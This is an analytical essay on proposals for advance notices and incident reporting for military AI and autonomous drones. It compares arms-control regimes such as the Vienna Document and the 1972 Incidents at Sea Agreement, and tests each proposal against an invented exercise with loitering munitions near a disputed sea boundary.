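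Regional talks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with AI, as the deadlock in the OSCE shows. That is a reason to want a worldwide process as well, and the Secretary-General recommended that the General Assembly take concrete steps towards one at its next session. Singapore was open to a new working group, but other states thought it was too early for any new UN process.

The Assembly took a more limited step, agreeing in 2025 to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026, as Bruun and colleagues report. Informal exchanges suit a subject on which governments still disagree about basic terms. A state could use them to propose a draft notice without committing anyone to it, but they cannot oblige states to send notices.

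### The October initiative and the November decision

In the summer of 2026, UNIDIR set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. On 20 October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced that the centre would start a forum on military AI two days later, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The forum would bring together governments, companies and researchers from around the world.

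Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, and the ABC News report does not mention notices or exchanges of military data. The related projects he described deal with voluntary guidelines for companies and the misuse of AI by armed groups. He did cite the planned US–China alert system for AI as evidence that major powers were prepared to act.

The centre's funding may be the most promising part, because the United States, China and Russia have all contributed, even though the first two did not join the 2026 REAIM document and Russia rejects the summits altogether. A forum that their officials are willing to attend could test a notification form in an exercise. But funding a research centre is a much smaller commitment than telling a rival where one's drones will be, and UNIDIR has no power to require such notices.

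The Geneva talks reached their own deadline in November, at a week-long review conference of the weapons convention. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Their proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing governments to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

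Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The day before the agreement, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026) had named Russia as the country holding up the talks. Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, so the final wording had to be acceptable to the governments that wanted the fewest limits.

The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots' undated announcement, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, shows that the subject can attract a large majority. A majority of that size could recommend advance notices of exercises and deployments, but it could not make a country with many autonomous drones send them.

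ABC News' report on the new Geneva mandate does not mention transparency or notification, either as part of the mandate or among treaty supporters' demands. A short news report could have left out a minor clause, so the mandate may still mention them. But the omission suggests that neither subject was prominent in the final bargaining, which concerned human control and whether to begin work on a treaty.

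The experts could still add such measures to the accord over the next two years. The most likely is Russia's proposal to exchange information on the 2019 principles, because Russia could veto anything stricter. For advance notice of deployments, a government would first have to propose it, and treaty supporters would then need reassurance that announcing a weapon does not make it lawful.

Their original worry about confidence-building may also become more pressing. If the accord is voluntary, much of it could consist of information exchanges, which governments that oppose a treaty could cite as proof that the talks had succeeded.

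## What the proposals borrow from conventional arms regimes and what fails to carry over

Most proposals for military AI notifications take their form from an older arrangement, usually the Vienna Document, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement or the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The table compares the proposals, starting with the autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre outlined for CNAS (2021). "Blank" means the proposal leaves the point open. Where a proposal names no older model, the table gives the closest one, if any.

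| Proposal or document | Trigger | Lead time | Content | Recipient | Means of checking | Regime borrowed from | Government response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, incidents agreement | Possible deployment in a disputed area | Blank | Blank | The other side's military | Watching how craft behave | 1972 agreement, prize law | No government appears to have taken it up |
| CNAS, draft US–China rules | Loss of control; declaring an area for unarmed craft | Blank | That a craft is out of control; the area | United States or China | Radar and sight, for movement and some weapons | 1972 agreement, CUES, 2014 US–China memorandum on encounters | No public sign of adoption |
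| Egel, register | Owning autonomous weapons | Blank | Types, autonomous functions, doctrine | OSCE states | Visits and observation | Vienna Document | Blank |
| Miotto, voluntary measures | Incidents; new AI-equipped weapons; regular planning data | After the event, or with regular data | Place, equipment and type of incident; budgets and doctrine | OSCE states | Questions and demonstrations | Vienna Document | One OSCE discussion in 2025, no decision; Russia opposed another |
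| Marijan, notices | Cross-border mishaps; "major" tests and deployments | Blank | Blank | Other states | Blank | Hotlines | Blank |
| Qi, incident template | AI-linked incident | "Promptly" afterwards | Time window, likely cause, containment | United States or China | Blank | Hotlines | The two governments agreed in 2026 to set up an AI channel; its threshold is unclear |
| UNIDIR, 2024 list | Blank | Yearly, for military talks | Doctrine and escalation scenarios | Other militaries | Blank | Existing UN and space measures | Delegates scored the talks 3.4 out of 4 for acceptability |
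| UNIDIR, 2025 road map | "Certain" AI-enabled exercises or deployments | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank | Vienna Document | Absent from the UN's summary of states' views |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing the text | Blank | "Appropriate information" | The public | Blank | Pentagon and NATO principles | About 60 endorsers; the process stopped in 2025 |
| GC REAIM, incidents agreement | Blank | Blank | "Degrees of transparency" | Blank | Blank | 1972 agreement | Left out of the 2026 summit document |
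| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Blank | Blank | Policies and oversight arrangements | Blank | Possible visits | Blank | 45 endorsers, without the United States or China |
| Pakistan, UN catalogue | Regular reporting | Blank | Capabilities and risks | The UN | Blank | UN Register | The General Assembly agreed only to informal exchanges |

None of the proposals in the table specifies a notice period in days, whereas the Vienna Document requires 42 days and the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement three to five. Drafters have mostly borrowed the older regimes' communication channels, such as contact points, hotlines and annual reports, and left out their deadlines and thresholds.

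In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to restrain weapons from antiquity onwards to learn why some succeeded. They found that simple, clear limits, such as "no gas", hold better than ambiguous ones. Their cases concern restraint rather than notices, but clarity matters at least as much for a notice, because an officer has to know whether to send one. Two of their other conditions for success favour notices. An agreement is easier when few countries need to join, and two neighbours are enough to exchange notices. States must also be able to comply, which is easy when they only have to send a form.

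### An invented exercise

In an invented case, a country plans a 14-day exercise near a sea boundary that its neighbour disputes. It will use 300 personnel, 20 uncrewed vessels and 400 loitering munitions, which are small drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. On day six, engineers install a software update that changes how the munitions recognise targets. On day nine, one of the vessels drifts across the disputed boundary.

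Suppose both countries have accepted every arrangement below, including those written for other states, and that the host does only what each text requires.

The Vienna Document would not require the host to announce anything. The host has 300 personnel, a thirtieth of the 9,000-troop threshold, and no tanks or artillery. Its 400 flights would be double the 200-sortie threshold if each munition counted as an aircraft, but that threshold applies only to aircraft supporting a land exercise.

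The 1972 agreement does better, although it is older and requires less information. Munitions diving into targets endanger ships and aircraft, so the host would have to announce the area to avoid three to five days ahead, but would not have to explain why. This requirement would apply only on the high seas, so it might not help if the disputed line ran through territorial waters.

| Rule or proposal | Before day one | Day six: new software | Day nine: vessel crosses the line |
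|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document | Nothing | Nothing | A quick explanation through contact points, if the host treats the drift as a hazardous incident |
| 1972 agreement | Danger area, three to five days ahead | Nothing | A report through naval attachés if there is a collision or other mishap |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Word of a possible deployment; no deadline | Nothing, unless the neighbour asks | Answers by hotline, if one exists |
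| CNAS | Nothing, unless the host declares an area for unarmed craft | Nothing | A message that the vessel is out of control; no deadline |
| Egel | Type of munition and its autonomous functions; perhaps an invitation to watch training | Perhaps a corrected entry; no deadline | Nothing |
| Miotto | AI budgets and equipment, in regular planning data | Nothing | An explanation, then an entry in a shared record |
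| Marijan | A notice, if the host considers the exercise "major" | Nothing | A message by secure channel, if the drift has consequences across the border |
| Qi | Nothing | Nothing | A completed template, "promptly", if AI caused the drift |
| UNIDIR, 2024 list | Perhaps a yearly talk about similar scenarios | Nothing | Nothing |
| UNIDIR, 2025 road map | A notice, if this is one of the "certain" exercises | Nothing | An incident report; no deadline |
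| Political Declaration | General information on how the host applies the principles | Nothing; its own staff should test the update | Nothing |
| GC REAIM | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| REAIM Pathways | General policies, if the host chooses to share them | Nothing | A call, if the two sides have arranged a crisis line |
| Pakistan | An entry in the catalogue | Perhaps a change in the next report | Nothing |

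The neighbour would therefore hear most about a drifting boat and might hear nothing about a recent change in how 400 munitions recognise targets, although that change could matter far more if one of the munitions strayed.

Qi's template also shows a problem with making AI the trigger for notification. If a broken rudder caused the drift, it might not be an AI incident, and the host might need days to find out. The neighbour needs the message before then. A rule based on the vessel's position would avoid this, because the host could report the crossing first and explain it later.

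### How the older regimes have performed

Incidents between the American and Soviet navies became fewer and less severe after the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, but relations were also improving in the early 1970s, and Horowitz thinks the agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

In the best-known violation, in February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The Americans had entered waters that Moscow claimed as territorial, to assert a right of passage. Advance notice would not have settled that dispute, and might have given the Soviet ships more time to prepare. The same problem could arise in the hypothetical case.

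Newer agreements have had similar trouble. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters in 2014, but their warships nearly collided in the South China Sea in 2018, and a Chinese warship cut close to an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. CNAS adds that a violation during a crisis could give the other side a reason to retaliate, so a broken agreement may be worse than none. Breaking one part can also weaken the rest. Some Indians now consider their country's border agreements with China nearly meaningless because both sides regularly violate them.

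Rivals do sometimes keep a limited communication channel working. *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a report for the Arms Control Association (Bugos, 2023), cites the line that the American and Russian militaries set up to avoid accidental clashes in Syria. Both had pilots in the same airspace, which gave each a strong reason to answer calls on the line, but that reason is weaker when the craft are uncrewed.

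The Vienna Document was least effective when its members most needed it. The OSCE says they are supposed to reissue it at least every five years, but the 2011 edition is still the latest. *Vienna Document*, an online reference article, reports that Western governments gave it low priority in the 2000s and that full updates stopped after the fighting in Ukraine began in 2014.

Russia found ways to hold large exercises with little notice or scrutiny. In late February 2014, as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea, President Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops, to which the 42-day notice rule did not apply. For the Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which the host must invite observers. Western governments believed the real number was much higher.

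PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia be more open about surprise readiness checks and allow full observation of major exercises. It also wanted to change the document in ways that suited Russia, including by adding measures for naval forces and inspections of American missile defence bases in Europe. Naval measures would also be useful for uncrewed vessels, though the think tank proposed them for other reasons.

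By then Russia was also withdrawing from discussion. In February 2021 its high-level delegates missed the OSCE's military doctrine seminar for the first time, according to SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document*. Miotto hopes states will discuss their AI doctrine at this seminar.

In February 2022, Ukraine used the procedure for unusual military activity to ask Russia about the forces near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours. Russian troops were holding a joint exercise in Belarus that was due to end on 20 February. The troops stayed past that date, and some of them crossed into Ukraine on 24 February.

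The document did not stop the invasion, and no notification system could have. It did give governments two signs that something was wrong: an unanswered question and troops who had not gone home on time. Those signs added fairly little to the satellite pictures and American intelligence warnings governments already had, but they might be worth more to a country that has neither.

Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms has declined, even though tanks and warships are easy to count and many arms sales are already public. More than 120 governments reported in its best years in the early 2000s, but in most years of the past decade about half that number or fewer did. Declarations of biological research have had similar gaps.

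When one country sells tanks to another, both can report the sale to the Register, so one government's return may reveal what the other left out. Pakistan's catalogue of military AI would lack this check, because nobody else has to report on software that an army writes for itself. The catalogue would therefore probably be less complete than the Register, and errors in it would be harder to find.

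### Thresholds that count people

The Vienna Document would not require notification of the invented exercise, mainly because it involves so few people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. In October 2025, Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A force can now do great damage with a few hundred soldiers, so the objection holds against any threshold based only on the number of troops.

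States could still base notification on counts of equipment instead of troops, as the Vienna Document already does with tanks and artillery. A new rule could require notice of any exercise with more than, say, 50 uncrewed craft, but it would count a hand-launched camera drone the same as a large armed one. Organisers could also split an exercise into several smaller ones to stay under the threshold, and the other side would struggle to count small craft.

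Distance may be a better trigger than force size. The host could give advance notice of any exercise with armed uncrewed craft within 50 kilometres of a disputed line, however many it used. Such a rule would miss a large force further away, but it would cover the places where a stray drone is most likely to cause alarm. Governments would still have to agree on where the line is, or at least on which area they dispute. They may also resist any change, since OSCE members have kept the 9,000-troop threshold even though a 2012 resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly called for lower thresholds.

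Another possibility is to require notice of individual launches. Members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement among 143 countries, announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. Bugos mentions the code as a candidate for extension to drones and autonomous weapons. Announcing each launch suits rare events, but drones can be launched in large numbers. Russia was launching about 170 Shahed-type drones a day in October 2025. Nobody would announce wartime attacks, but large peacetime exercises could also produce more notices than a duty officer could read. For drones, one notice per exercise would be more practical.

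### Autonomy that nobody can see

Bugos cites a warning that no country can verify the quality or scope of another's military AI. This defeats measures that depend on a rival believing a government's claims about its software. If a state used Egel's register to describe how its munitions choose targets, a neighbour could not confirm the entry, and a visit would show only how the munitions behaved that day.

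The objection limits what a notice about place and time can cover but does not rule it out. The host could announce all its uncrewed craft without saying which are autonomous, and the neighbour could check many of the facts that CNAS considers observable, such as position and markings. Miotto concentrates on hardware for the same reason. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states can sometimes rely on their own intelligence, so checking need not involve inspectors.

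A drawback of requiring notice for all uncrewed craft is that the notices will cover many ordinary remotely piloted drones. But the distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous craft is becoming less useful, since many of those drones may switch to autonomous operation when jammed, and some weapons already in service, such as Israel's Harpy loitering munition, can select targets themselves.

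### Software that changes after the notice

The update on day six is the hardest part of the example. If the host had announced that its munitions would attack only floating targets with a certain marking, the update could make that notice false. The host could send a correction, but it might not know how the updated munitions would behave until they had flown. If the host had to give notice of every update, the neighbour would receive many messages that it could not check or easily understand.

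A promise not to change the software during an exercise would solve this in theory, but the neighbour could not verify it, and the host would have good reason to break it if engineers found a dangerous fault.

This objection rules out any description of what a system will do that is too detailed to stay accurate after an update. It restricts an ordinary notice to outer limits, such as the dates, the area, the maximum height and a minimum distance from the boundary. The host would have to issue a new notice after an update only if it changed those limits. The neighbour would know where the munitions should not be, but not how they recognise targets.

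Faulty software could still send a munition past the limits. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that human forces break limits too, citing the Battle of New Orleans, which soldiers fought after a peace treaty because the news had not reached them. But a bad update could affect all 400 munitions at once, so a notice for a large group should include a telephone number that someone will answer throughout the exercise.

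### What a notice reveals

Scharre and Lamberth share the worry that openness exposes weaknesses, and this worry is a decisive objection to giving an adversary code or a list of known failures. States on either side of a disputed boundary also have no obvious reason to fill in GC REAIM's capabilities database honestly.

The dates and area of an exercise reveal much less, because the neighbour will probably see it on radar when it starts. But advance notice gives a rival time to send a ship to record the drones' radio signals, and with 42 days' warning it could plan a full intelligence operation. The three to five days' notice in the 1972 agreement would reduce that risk and still leave time to tell the officers watching the boundary. The host could omit radio frequencies from the notice unless ships needed them for safety.

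Bugos proposes notification for even more secret activities, with nuclear-armed states exchanging the schedules and broad plans of their cyber exercises, along with procedures for observing them. States could then disclose an exercise without revealing the methods that soldiers practise in it, and they could do the same for drone exercises.

Another worry is that honest countries would lose more than those that cheat. Horowitz and Scharre note that democracies are often more likely to keep their agreements, and that a country could expose itself by cutting its AI programmes in the belief that a rival would do the same. This argument is strong against limits on weapons but weaker against notices, since a country that gives notice keeps all its drones.

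### False notices

A government could announce an exercise to hide an attack, as Russia did with its exercise in Belarus. But a precise announcement can also help expose the lie. Russia had announced an end date, so other governments could see that the troops had stayed too long.

The same logic applies to the hypothetical case. If the host had promised to keep its vessels ten kilometres from the line, the neighbour could have contacted the host as soon as one came within nine. Without that promise, the neighbour would have had no agreed distance at which to raise a concern.

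Drones leave much less time to react than an army does. Four days passed between the date Russia's 2022 exercise in Belarus was due to end and the invasion of Ukraine, whereas a munition flying at 120 kilometres an hour would cover 20 kilometres in ten minutes. If an exercise notice persuaded a neighbouring state's officers to wait for an explanation, the delay could be disastrous.

Because a notice could be deceptive, any plan that relies on one to lower an air defence alert fails. Officers could still use the notice in a more limited way, by keeping the same alert, treating craft inside the announced area as probably part of the exercise, and calling the host if any left it. In the invented case, they would call about the drifting vessel before it reached the line on day nine.
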